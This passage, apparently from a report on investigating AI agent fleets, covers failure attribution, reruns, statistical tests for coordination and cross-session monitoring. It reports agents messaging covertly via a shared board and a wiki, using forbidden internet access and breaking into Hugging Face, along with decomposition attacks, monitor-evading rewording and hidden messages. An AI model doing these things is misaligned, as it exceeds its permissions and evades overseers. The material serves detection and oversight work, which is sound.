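Scores on some newer tests are higher. One of them, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they know which step was responsible (*ReCast*, 2026). In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested three models on 311 of these runs, each 30 steps long. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 58.8% of them, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%.

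Xu and Gao also found a serious flaw in this part of the benchmark. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the inserted error, so always picking the last step with reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time, even without reading the reasoning. Models they trained on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when they added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so their scores of just under 60% are more believable.

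Inserted errors may also differ from those that agents make on their own. Xu and Gao examined another dataset that includes 55 natural failures, and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found the first faulty turn in 54.5% of them (95% interval roughly 40% to 68%). That accuracy is enough to help an investigator decide where to look first, but not to assign blame. In all these tests, the whole failure was in one record, whereas an investigator of a fleet may have to find the cause in a different session from the failure.

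Some of the disagreement comes from the definition of a cause. Suppose one agent invents a fact at step 3 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 5. Zhang and colleagues would say step 3 caused the failure. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the system could still have recovered until then. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that failures often have no single true cause and that benchmarks based on a single cause make models look worse than they are. An investigator can avoid the problem by reporting both steps, since the shop would probably want to fix both.

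### Running it again without one input

A transcript can't contain the run that would have happened if one input had been missing. To find out about that run, an analyst can restore the situation before the step in question, remove the input and let the agent continue. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) gives the effect of an event e as

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e),

where τ is the run and U measures its result, for example 1 if the agent did something harmful and 0 if it did not.

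A model's output is partly random, so a single rerun proves little. Suppose the agent in session s-61 deleted old customer records, and failures.csv contained a note recommending the deletion. An analyst reruns the session 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. The agent deletes the records in 14 runs with the note and 6 without. The note raises the deletion rate by an estimated 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 68. Detecting an effect of 10 points four times out of five would take about 400 reruns of each version, which is expensive if a session runs to millions of tokens.

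Even unlimited reruns may not show whether the note caused the deletion in the original run. If the agent's true deletion rate is 70% with the note and 30% without it, the Fréchet bounds imply that it would delete the records with the note but not without it in 40% to 70% of runs. Given that it deleted them with the note, the probability that it would not have done so without the note is between 57% (40/70) and 100%. To narrow this range, the analyst would have to repeat the same run with the same random choices and change only the note.

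Repeating a run exactly is hard, even without a language model. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had a fixed program use tools that sometimes failed at random, saved 24 situations and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved data did not include the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the error. None of the replay methods for AI agents that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed reports how often its replays match the original.

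Commercial models add a source of variation that customers cannot control. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a finding that the same request can produce different output depending on how busy the server is, because the way the server groups requests affects the calculation. Analysts will therefore often have to compare how frequently an outcome occurs across many reruns. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) presents open-source software for this. The software can also estimate the joint effect of several steps, which matters when, for example, two messages contain the same password. Removing only one changes nothing, but removing both might have prevented a break-in. So far, the developer has validated the method only on artificial examples with known causes.

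Replaying a whole fleet would be far harder. If an analyst removed one message from the July board, the agents that had read it might write different messages, and the recorded replies would then no longer fit. The analyst would have to rerun hundreds of agents, along with working copies of the package store and Hugging Face's systems. A much more practical option is to rerun one agent's next step with and without the message, keeping everything else the agent had read the same. This would test whether the message changed that step, but not how it affected the rest of the attack.

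## Can logs tell coordination from similar behaviour?

Rerunning an agent without a particular message helps only if the analyst already suspects that message. Often the analyst has noticed only that many sessions did the same odd thing. This is weak evidence of *coordination*, in which instances adjust to one another, because copies of one model may well do it independently.

Sessions can resemble one another for four main reasons, and each should leave a different pattern in the logs.

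| Reason for the similarity | Where it should appear | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | In all sessions with that model, including other operators' | Switching to another model |
| Same instructions | In all sessions with that prompt | Editing the prompt |
| Same environment | In sessions that meet the same fault, file or deadline, from the moment it exists | Removing the fault, file or deadline |
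| Communication | In sessions that received something from another session, and only afterwards | Closing the channel |

Agents that share instructions can easily look as if they are communicating. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, many agents wrote about "my human". In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found the phrase in an instruction file that the platform supplied, though it looks like a habit the agents picked up from one another. The share of posts containing it fell from 17.2% to 4.4% after a shutdown of the site, which according to Li temporarily disrupted the file's suggestions.

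Agents can also make matching choices without any contact. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that leading models struggled to do this in simple games with unfamiliar partners. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) reports that newer agents succeed, even with partners from other model families. So a match between two different models doesn't prove contact either.

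### How alike would they be without contact?

A *null model* is a calculation of how alike sessions would look if they had no contact. Suppose two of the shop's agents, A and B, each query the mail log in 48 of the 480 minutes of a working day, with 12 minutes in common. To see whether 12 is a lot, the analyst keeps A's minutes as they are, scatters B's at random over the day, and counts the shared minutes. Over thousands of repetitions, the average is about 4.8 (48 × 48 / 480), and only about one repetition in 850 gives 12 or more.

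This null model assumes that B is equally likely to query the log at any time. But suppose alerts about failed e-mails arrived during 60 of the 480 minutes, and each agent made half its queries then. The analyst should now shuffle B's 24 busy minutes only among the 60 with alerts, and the other 24 among the remaining 420. The expected number of shared minutes becomes

24 × 24 / 60 + 24 × 24 / 420 = 11.0.

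| Null model | Expected shared minutes | Chance of 12 or more |
|---|---|---|
| B's queries fall anywhere in the day | 4.8 | 0.1% |
| B's queries follow the alerts as they really did | 11.0 | 40% |

The alerts are enough to explain the 12 shared minutes. If there had been 20, the second null model would give a chance of roughly one in 10,000, and the analyst would have to look for another cause, such as communication or a second shared trigger. The busy minutes should come from the log of alerts, because defining them as the minutes when both agents were active would build any real coordination into the null model and hide it.

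Shuffling works for timing, but to test what agents write or do, it is better to compare their sessions with others that had the same model, instructions and kind of task but no opportunity for contact. In the earlier example, 40 of 300 sessions (13%) sent the same unusual apology after opening a shared folder that contained it. If 12% of similar sessions had used that apology before the folder existed, the model's habits would be enough to explain the 13%. If none had, those habits would be a poor explanation, though a recent change to the prompt might still be a good one.

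### A false alarm about agents that did communicate

In September 2026, researchers who call themselves the Nightingale Collective reported that thousands of agents had used a small German wiki as a message board for about six weeks, passing one another answers to timed research questions. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI models. This incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) uses the public data to test whether the agents' coordination also appears in the timing of their edits.

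The test takes pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours, counts how many pairs come from two different agents, and compares this with the count after shuffling the agents' names. A mistake in Murtuza's first attempt produced a p-value of 0.0005, which looks like strong evidence of coordination. The program had already discarded all pairs by a single agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs were from different agents, and shuffling the names could only lower that number. With 2,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005, and the program would have produced it for almost any data. Murtuza noticed the mistake because the total number of pairs equalled the number from different agents.

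In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.6%) came from different agents. This is significantly fewer than the shuffles produced, because agents often edited their own pages several times in a row. Someone who relied on this test would have concluded that the agents weren't coordinating, although they were openly sending one another messages. Murtuza found 4,320 revisions containing words used in these messages, such as "relay" and "cohort". An earlier search for ordinary words like "message" and "reply" had found 33.

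A few popular places can dominate any count of coincidences. The corrected figures leave out eight general pages, including the wiki's front page, that visitors tend to edit whether or not they are connected. Including those pages raises the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 and the share from different agents to 95.2%.

### Linking sessions through rare actions

Researchers who study influence campaigns on social media have long had to find groups of accounts that only pretend to be independent. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, link accounts that share unusual actions. For a fleet, their method would work like this:

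1. Choose a kind of action that independent sessions would rarely share, such as opening a particular file, and list which sessions took it.
2. Give rare actions more weight. A common weight is log(N / n), where N is the number of sessions and n is the number that took the action. In a fleet of 1,000, a file that 900 sessions opened gets a weight of 0.1, and a file that five sessions opened gets 5.3.
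3. Link pairs of sessions according to how similar their weighted lists are, and drop the weak links.
4. Treat sessions that are still connected as a group, and read their logs.

In one case study, Pacheco and colleagues linked Twitter accounts that had posted the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. For 22 October 2018, this produced 32 groups. The largest contained 404 accounts, all of which had posted through the same gun control campaign app. The app explains the identical hashtags, so the accounts' owners need not have been in contact.

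The method assumes that genuine users are "somewhat independent of each other", but copies of one model are not. The weights partly correct for this, because an action that the whole fleet takes gets a weight near zero, but they don't correct for rare tasks. If five of the 1,000 sessions handle orders in an old currency, all five may open the same obscure exchange-rate table and end up strongly linked. The analyst should therefore measure how rare an action is among sessions with the same kind of task.

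The third step needs a null model as well. In three of the five case studies, Pacheco and colleagues kept the strongest 0.5% or 1% of links. This rule keeps some links even when nobody coordinates. They suggest shuffling the data to find which links could be due to chance, but leave that to future work.

The best evidence for linking copies of one model is an action that uses something the model could not have come up with alone, such as a long random password that a program generated in another session. Names that models choose are much weaker evidence, because copies can choose the same name independently. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 nano agents saved results in a shared store under names such as "calc" and "temp". They accidentally overwrote one another's entries and then read them back. Agents appeared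 to use one another's data in 17 of 50 runs, but only two of those runs included an agent reading an entry under a name it had not used itself.

Language models also make it easier to hide coordination. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of influence campaigns on Telegram, notes that language models make it easy to avoid surface signals such as many accounts pushing the same content. In *For Your Eyes Only* (2026), isolated copies of a model had to convey a hidden word to one another through ordinary text. Most of the seven models tested did much worse under tighter rules, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well when an inspector screened the messages.

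Rules designed to detect coordination on human platforms can pick up ordinary automation on a platform for agents. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classifies 115,232 of 174,458 agents (66.1%) as coordinated puppet accounts. One rule flagged 98,504 agents for posting at least three times in a row with less than a second between posts, and another flagged 80,960 for near-identical posts. A single automated account can trigger either rule. The rule for more than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds flagged only 27. The study's manual check upheld 94% of a sample of 200 flagged accounts, but the 66.1% is probably a better measure of automation than of coordination.

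### Patterns that no pair of logs contains

Some methods look for statistical dependence instead of shared actions. *Transfer entropy* measures how much A's past helps to predict B's next action for someone who already knows B's past:

T(A → B) = H(B's next action | B's past) − H(B's next action | B's past and A's past),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If A's actions are coin flips and B repeats each one a minute later, T(A → B) is 1 bit per minute and T(B → A) is zero. The measure gives a direction, but B need not be copying A. The logs would look the same if both agents reacted to a series of random alerts that always reached A a minute earlier.

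Comparing logs two at a time can also miss a pattern entirely. Suppose that in every minute, agents A, B and C each either call a tool once or don't call it, and the total number of calls is always even.

| A | B | C | Share of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

For any two of the three agents, all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common, so each pair looks independent. But the logs of any two agents together determine what the third did.

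*Partial information decomposition* describes such cases by splitting the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts: what only the first provides, what only the second provides, what both provide (redundancy), and what they provide only in combination (synergy). In the example, A and B together provide 1 bit about C, all of it synergy. If all three agents instead made the same random choice each time, A and B would still provide 1 bit about C, but all of it would be redundancy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information. Copies that merely behave alike should therefore show redundancy.

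Synergy is harder to explain by shared habits, but it doesn't prove that the agents communicated. A program that hands out jobs and always wakes either two of the three agents or none could produce the table above even if the agents never communicated.

Searching a fleet for such patterns also requires a lot of data. With 300 instances, there are about 4.5 million groups of three. If the instances acted independently and at random, each group would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of making an even number of calls in each of the first ten minutes, so about 4,350 groups would show this pattern by chance. After 40 minutes, probably none would. Larger groups are much harder to search, and Riedl and Rosas write that the full decomposition becomes intractable with six or more variables.

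In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses or the size of the group, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all lower their guesses after hearing "too high", the total can fall too far, so it helps if they react differently. Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The first contained only the rules, the second added a personality for each agent, and the third also told agents to think about what the others might do.

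Riedl built two null models from the recorded guesses. One mixes up which agent made which guess. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern over time but breaks its alignment with the other agents. For all three prompts, synergy was higher on average in the recorded guesses than in the shuffled data. The guesses of three agents together helped predict the group's next error only with the third prompt. Success rates did not differ significantly between prompts.

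These results hold for many groups taken together. In one of the main tests, about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and the evidence became strong only after Riedl combined the p-values of all groups. An analyst with the log of one fleet would learn little from that test. The agents in the game adjusted to one another because everyone's guesses affected the feedback, but they never exchanged messages, so even a clear positive result would not show whether agents communicated.

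Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 gave similar results, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed at the game. There is little independent confirmation of his results. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares language models with people in a group guessing game and finds most of the models' groups less stable than the human groups, but it doesn't repeat Riedl's measurements.

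### Are people directing the agents?

On public platforms, one person may be directing several agents. Li cites the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 human accounts operated Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents, and other investigators found that people could post as any agent on the site. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), however, describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop.

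Li tried to use the timing of posts to separate human direction from the agents' own behaviour. The software behind most agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, but a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average time between posts. Li takes a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1.

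The lower limit is probably too strict. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts on a random quarter of those wakings, with no human involved, would score √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87, so Li's method would not count it as autonomous. A person who schedules an agent's posts at fixed times would also produce a low score. Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown, after which agents had to log in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that agents under human influence returned first. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Li writes that the regular agents resumed first because they needed no manual work, so the shutdown can't show whether the method works.

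Li's evidence is stronger for four very active accounts, which wrote 32% of all comments. When several of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. All four favoured new posts, so they might be expected to comment at similar times, but on average they commented about 12 minutes after a post appeared. If they had reacted independently, with exponentially distributed delays, the median gap would have been about eight minutes. One script probably ran all four. Their comments were more varied than those of other accounts, so a search for similar text could have missed them.

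*MoltNet* (2026), a study of 148,000 Moltbook agents, reports that early hostile posts in a thread lead to more conflict in later replies, and calls this contagion. That may be right, but the same pattern could appear if a provocative topic made each agent hostile separately, or if people prompted their agents to join a fight.

### Closing the channel for half of the sessions

An operator can avoid much of the guesswork about coordination by changing the channel that agents share and checking whether their results change. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each of two agents half of a calculation, so that neither could find the answer alone. Two further agents had unrelated tasks. All four could save notes in a store that their instructions presented as their own workspace, and nothing told them that other agents existed. With a shared store, both GPT-6 Astra agents working on the calculation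 submitted the right answer in 49 of 50 runs. When each agent had a private store with the same tools and description, none of the 50 runs succeeded. A second researcher, who rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, got 47 successful runs with the shared store and none with private stores.

The agents with half a calculation saved notes in all 50 runs whether the store was shared or private, so a log of writes would have looked much the same in both cases. They used the private store more, 6.2 times per agent compared with 5.0 for the shared one, as they kept looking for a value that never arrived.

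The shop could run a similar experiment on the unusual apology. For the next 300 failed confirmations, it would randomly assign 150 sessions to use the shared folder and give each of the other 150 a private copy of the folder's original contents, without anything that sessions have added. Suppose 30 sessions with the shared folder send the apology and four of the others do. The difference is 17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 24. Both groups have the same model and instructions, and their mix of tasks differs only by chance, so these can't explain a gap of this size. The second group needs copies rather than empty folders, which would also lack any templates that employees had put there.

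The random draw is important. The German wiki's moderator spent weeks deleting the agents' pages, and Murtuza found that pages received on average 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁷). But the moderator chose which pages to delete, presumably soon after a burst of posts, so activity on those pages might have dropped anyway.

Such an experiment can underestimate the effect of a channel, because sessions that keep the shared folder have only half as many others to learn from. To avoid this, the shop could make the folder shared for everyone on some days and private for everyone on others, choosing the days at random. The experiment's results also apply only to the model and prompt it used. Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, and the number of runs in which a GPT-6 Astra agent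 read another agent's entry fell from 50 to 1. Gemini 3.7 Flash never coordinated in 100 runs of the original experiment, because its agents with half a calculation never saved their results. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, the model succeeded in all 50 runs. A fleet that shows no coordination today could therefore start coordinating after a model update or a small prompt edit.

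If both halves behave alike, the folder was probably not the channel, but no analysis can rule out channels that nobody logs. Days after the report on the German wiki, Fortune (2026) wrote that agents had reached 12 more websites. Cormac Slade Byrd of the Nightingale Collective told the magazine that the agents had "tried a variety of venues", and that some of the activity fell outside the period the original report covered.

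## Can a pattern spread thinly over many sessions be found?

The messages on the July board and the German wiki were easy to recognise once somebody found them. A pattern is harder to find when every session looks like ordinary work and only the combination is suspicious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes such a case. In mid-September 2025, the company discovered that a group it believes to be Chinese and state-sponsored was using Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into a handful of them.

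### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

GTG-1002's software divided each operation into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The malicious purpose was not visible to the instances, because the software kept track of the operation and combined the results of many sessions. The group's operators also told Claude they worked for security companies and were testing defences.

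Anthropic writes that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the campaign made several requests a second. Investigators then needed ten days to map it, and banned accounts as they identified them. The same tasks at a slower pace might have gone unnoticed for longer. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, has since adopted the campaign's way of working.

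A reviewer of single sessions can't easily stop such tasks, because honest people ask for the same things. If 999 out of 1,000 requests to scan a network come from its administrators and one comes from an intruder, the reviewer can't tell from the text which one to refuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that split-up tasks are much harder to detect than ordinary attempts to trick a model into a forbidden answer, especially when the user mixes in harmless requests. Keeping a memory of each user's requests worked better than judging each request alone. That only helps if the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same user.

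Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that requests alone may not show whether several accounts belong to the same person. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a program, and the pieces are dangerous only together. The accounts may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will assemble the pieces on another computer. The provider's record of requests can be identical in both cases, so no analysis of that record, including any summary or score computed from it, can distinguish them.

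Sun and colleagues also tested ten policies for deciding which requests to block, using 91 harmful tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. Each policy could block at most 1% of these honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too much, even the one that had an exact list of which request supplied which piece.

The proof allows a useful defence if honest customers keep their accounts for a long time and attackers always arrive through new ones, because a new account is then a warning sign. But that advantage disappears if attackers can try again after a refusal. The provider in this test has to decide before it answers, whereas an investigator can wait and collect evidence that the requests don't contain, such as identity records or logs from other companies.

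To review related sessions together, a provider first has to find them. Searching for similar wording often fails. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the harmless example of someone building a robot who asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. These questions share few words, while two strangers' questions about batteries may be nearly identical. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to group questions by the task they serve. It found related questions better than much larger models that search by general similarity. A second model then judges the new question together with the related ones. This can create false alarms, because innocent questions from several strangers may look like a plan when read together.

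### Three ways to read the same sessions

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compares three ways of looking for attacks that extend over many sessions. The test, CSTM-Bench, consists of 54 artificial scenarios. Each is a series of sessions with an agent in one of seven roles, such as customer support or code review, and a short policy defines what the agent may do. In 26 scenarios, somebody spreads an attack over several sessions, and about four of the scenario's 22 to 40 messages belong to the attack. Another 14 contain ordinary work. The last 14 are harmless but resemble an attack, for instance because a long series of routine approvals ends with one more request.

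The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judges every scenario, but it receives different material in each method:

- *Session by session:* the model reads each session alone, and one suspicious session is enough for an alarm.
- *Full log:* the model reads all users' messages to the agent in order of time.
- *Selected messages:* the model reads up to 50 messages that a separate program has picked out.

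The 54 scenarios come in two versions. To make the second, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the 113 sessions that the session-by-session method had flagged in attack scenarios. It had up to six attempts per session and had to keep details such as web addresses and file names. The method no longer flagged 90 of the 113 after the rewording. The harmless scenarios are the same in both versions.

| Method | Attacks found, first set | Attacks found, second set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, difficult cases |
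|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session by session | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

In the first set, every attack contained at least one session that looked suspicious by itself, so that set mainly tests whether surrounding material distracts the model. It did distract the model, which missed three attacks in the full log that it had caught when reading each session alone, even though the log never took up more than 15% of its input limit. Reading each session alone caught every attack in the first set, but it also raised an alarm in most of the difficult harmless cases.

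The second set contains 12 attacks in which no single session looked suspicious to the model. These are the attacks that test whether a method can find a thinly spread pattern. Azarafrooz lists which attacks each method missed, so readers can separate the results for these 12 from those for the other 14.

| Method | Attacks with a suspicious session | Attacks with no suspicious session |
|---|---|---|
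| Session by session | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Full log | 8 of 14 | 5 of 12 |
| Selected messages | 13 of 14 | 6 of 12 |

The model found 19 attacks when it read the selected messages and 13 when it read the full log. Almost all of that difference comes from attacks that were visible in at least one session. Of the 12 attacks that were not visible in any single session, the model found six with the selected messages and five with the full log, and all three methods missed five. Selecting messages evidently reduces distraction, but these results are weak evidence that it also helps the model connect sessions that each look innocent.

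### How the program selects messages

The selection program has to decide what to keep without knowing what will matter later. For each of the seven roles, a language model first writes example sentences that fit the agent's policy. The program turns every sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the examples' average μ and their spread Σ. A new message with embedding x gets the surprise score

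s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is low for messages close to the examples and high for unusual ones. The program keeps a message only if it scores above a threshold that 90% of the examples stay below. If it has more than 50 messages, it merges similar ones and keeps the text of the higher-scoring message as their representative. The model that looks for attacks then reads the remaining texts, most surprising first.

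The attack scenarios have at most 40 messages, all of which would fit into a memory of 50, so the limit played no part in finding the attacks. The improvement over the full log must come from dropping unsurprising messages, from the different order, or from the different instructions the model received with the selection. Azarafrooz leaves open how much the instructions contributed.

If a real fleet's harmless messages resemble the examples, about 10% of them will exceed the threshold, so a million messages would produce about 100,000 candidates for 50 places. Messages that are suspicious only in combination may well not be among the 50 most surprising. The program also scores each message on its own, and a well-divided attack defeats that approach.

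Azarafrooz presents the results as a first impression, and the samples are small. In the second set, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 52% to 88% with the selection and 30% to 70% with the full log. Comparing the two methods attack by attack is more informative. Seven attacks were found only by the selection and one only by the full log. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

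All the models that judged or reworded sessions belong to Anthropic's Claude family, so the rewording may work less well against other companies' models. Claude Opus 4.7 tailored the rewording to the session-by-session method, and no one has tested the selection against an attacker trying to get past it. Azarafrooz, who works at the security company Intrinsec AI, also tested an unnamed commercial selection program but left out its results.

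The paper is also inconsistent about the second set. Two passages give 14 as the number of attacks with no suspicious session left. If that were right, the session-by-session method should have found the other 12, but it found 14 and missed 12. The correct number is almost certainly 12, which the results and the abstract both use.

### Do prompts reveal more than later logs?

Azarafrooz argues that monitors should read prompts instead of waiting for the logs of what the agent did, because an attacker's purpose is clearest in the request. The argument uses *mutual information*, written I(G; X), which measures in bits how much X reduces one's uncertainty about the attacker's goal G. Suppose the goal affects the prompt P, the prompt affects the agent's actions A, and the actions affect the later log L, with no other connections:

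G → P → A → L.

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

I(G; P) ≥ I(G; A) ≥ I(G; L).

By the theorem, each step can lose information about the goal but can't add any. This holds only if the goal affects the log solely through the prompt, which is often not the case. For example, somebody might tell the shop's agent to send the weekly customer list to the address in a settings file. An employee and a thief could give this instruction in the same words, but the thief has changed the address beforehand. If the two are equally likely, the prompt provides 0 bits about who is asking, and a log that contains the address provides 1 bit. Payment details and network addresses can also contain information that the prompt lacks. Sun and colleagues, who use the same theorem, make an explicit exception for identity records and traces of what programs did.

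The argument also assumes that somebody had the goal before writing the prompt. Nobody asked the agents in the July incident to attack Hugging Face. That goal arose during the runs, so investigators had to look for it in the agents' reasoning and actions.

Even where the inequality holds, it concerns what an ideal analyst could learn. The model found more attacks with the 50 selected messages than with the full log, although the selection can't contain more information than the log it came from. CSTM-Bench doesn't test the claim about later logs either, because all three methods read only prompts. An analyst who can get both prompts and later logs loses no information by keeping both. The good reason to read prompts is that a monitor can react to them before the agent has done anything.

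### Summaries of summaries

A company with millions of sessions can also summarize each one before looking for patterns. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe how Anthropic does this for a version of Claude that can operate a computer. In their example, a user asks Claude to click a button on a website. The request could be part of a software test or a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. It's probably easier to tell which from thousands of clicks than from one, since a single click looks the same in both cases.

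Anthropic's method, *hierarchical summarisation*, has four steps:

1. A language model summarises each interaction in a few hundred tokens, including what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.
3. The report assigns a level of harm and refers to typical interactions.
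4. People read the reports with worrying ratings and check the originals.

The model has a list of possible harms but may also flag others. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which weren't on the list. By February 2025, the most harmful use Anthropic had found by anyone other than known testers was some advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to assess harm. Sumers and colleagues say reports on whole patterns are harder to evaluate. Reviewers read the report first, and looked at the cited interactions and a random sample only if they agreed that the report pointed to a possible violation. This method is good for catching false alarms but much less likely to reveal a harmful pattern that the report left out.

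An interaction can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so the first step may discard well over 99% of the text. The summariser has to choose what to keep before anyone has compared the sessions. A summary of one of the shop's sessions would probably cover the failed e-mail and its replacement, but not the wording of the apology, so an analyst who had only the summaries would miss that 40 of 300 sessions contained the same unusual phrase. Summaries can also omit credentials, file names and exact times, which often link one session to another. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face used such details to match their cases.

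A company can avoid part of this loss by copying identifiers and times into separate fields before it summarises the text. It should also keep the originals, because a later finding may change which details matter. Grouping the summaries by user splits the activity of an operator with a hundred accounts across a hundred separate reports. Anthropic uses another system, Clio, to look for patterns across many users.

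### What OpenAI found when it looked again

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI used language models to reread millions of past training and test runs. OpenAI says this search was better at recognising such behaviour because its investigators by then knew what to look for. In one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, had become much more common.

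A monitor that only counted incidents would miss a change in what those incidents involved. Suppose 100 sessions a day each contain one unauthorised message. On the first day, two of the messages involve shared data and the rest are harmless notes. A month later, 30 involve shared data. The daily total is still 100, but messages involving shared data have become 15 times as common.

The early signs were small. OpenAI found that agents sometimes left notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test a service, and that agents who found them inferred that they were not alone. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Others discovered such notes the next day and began to reply. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

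Some patterns appeared only when OpenAI compared tasks. Tasks that no model has solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. No single transcript could show this, but an analyst can calculate it from just the task number and the results of earlier attempts. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they were allowed to work longer.

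OpenAI now monitors agents' reasoning much more widely, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying the same incident, and a fairer test would use one that the system's designers didn't know about. OpenAI's report gives no false-alarm rate. Alerts also need a response, and the response was the weak point in June. Under the new rules, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

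### Ten cases among a million operators

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if what it looks for is rare. Suppose ten of a provider's million operators are running a hidden campaign. A detector flags 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of honest operators. It will catch nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 of the 999,990 honest ones. The share of alerts that are real is

(0.9 × 10) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990) = 9 / 10,009 ≈ 0.09%.

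If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alert, checking them all takes about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and finds nine real cases. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one more. Reducing false alarms helps far more. With one false alarm per 100,000 honest operators, there would be about ten false alerts to check along with the nine real ones.

It is hard to show that a detector is this accurate. In CSTM-Bench, the selected-message method raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 23%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 370,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Unusual but honest work causes more false alarms. If 1% of the million operators do work like the difficult scenarios, where the method raised false alarms in 3 of 14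 cases, they alone would cause about 2,100 false alarms.

Combining several checks can solve much of the problem. The following table assumes that each check has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and that the checks' errors are independent.

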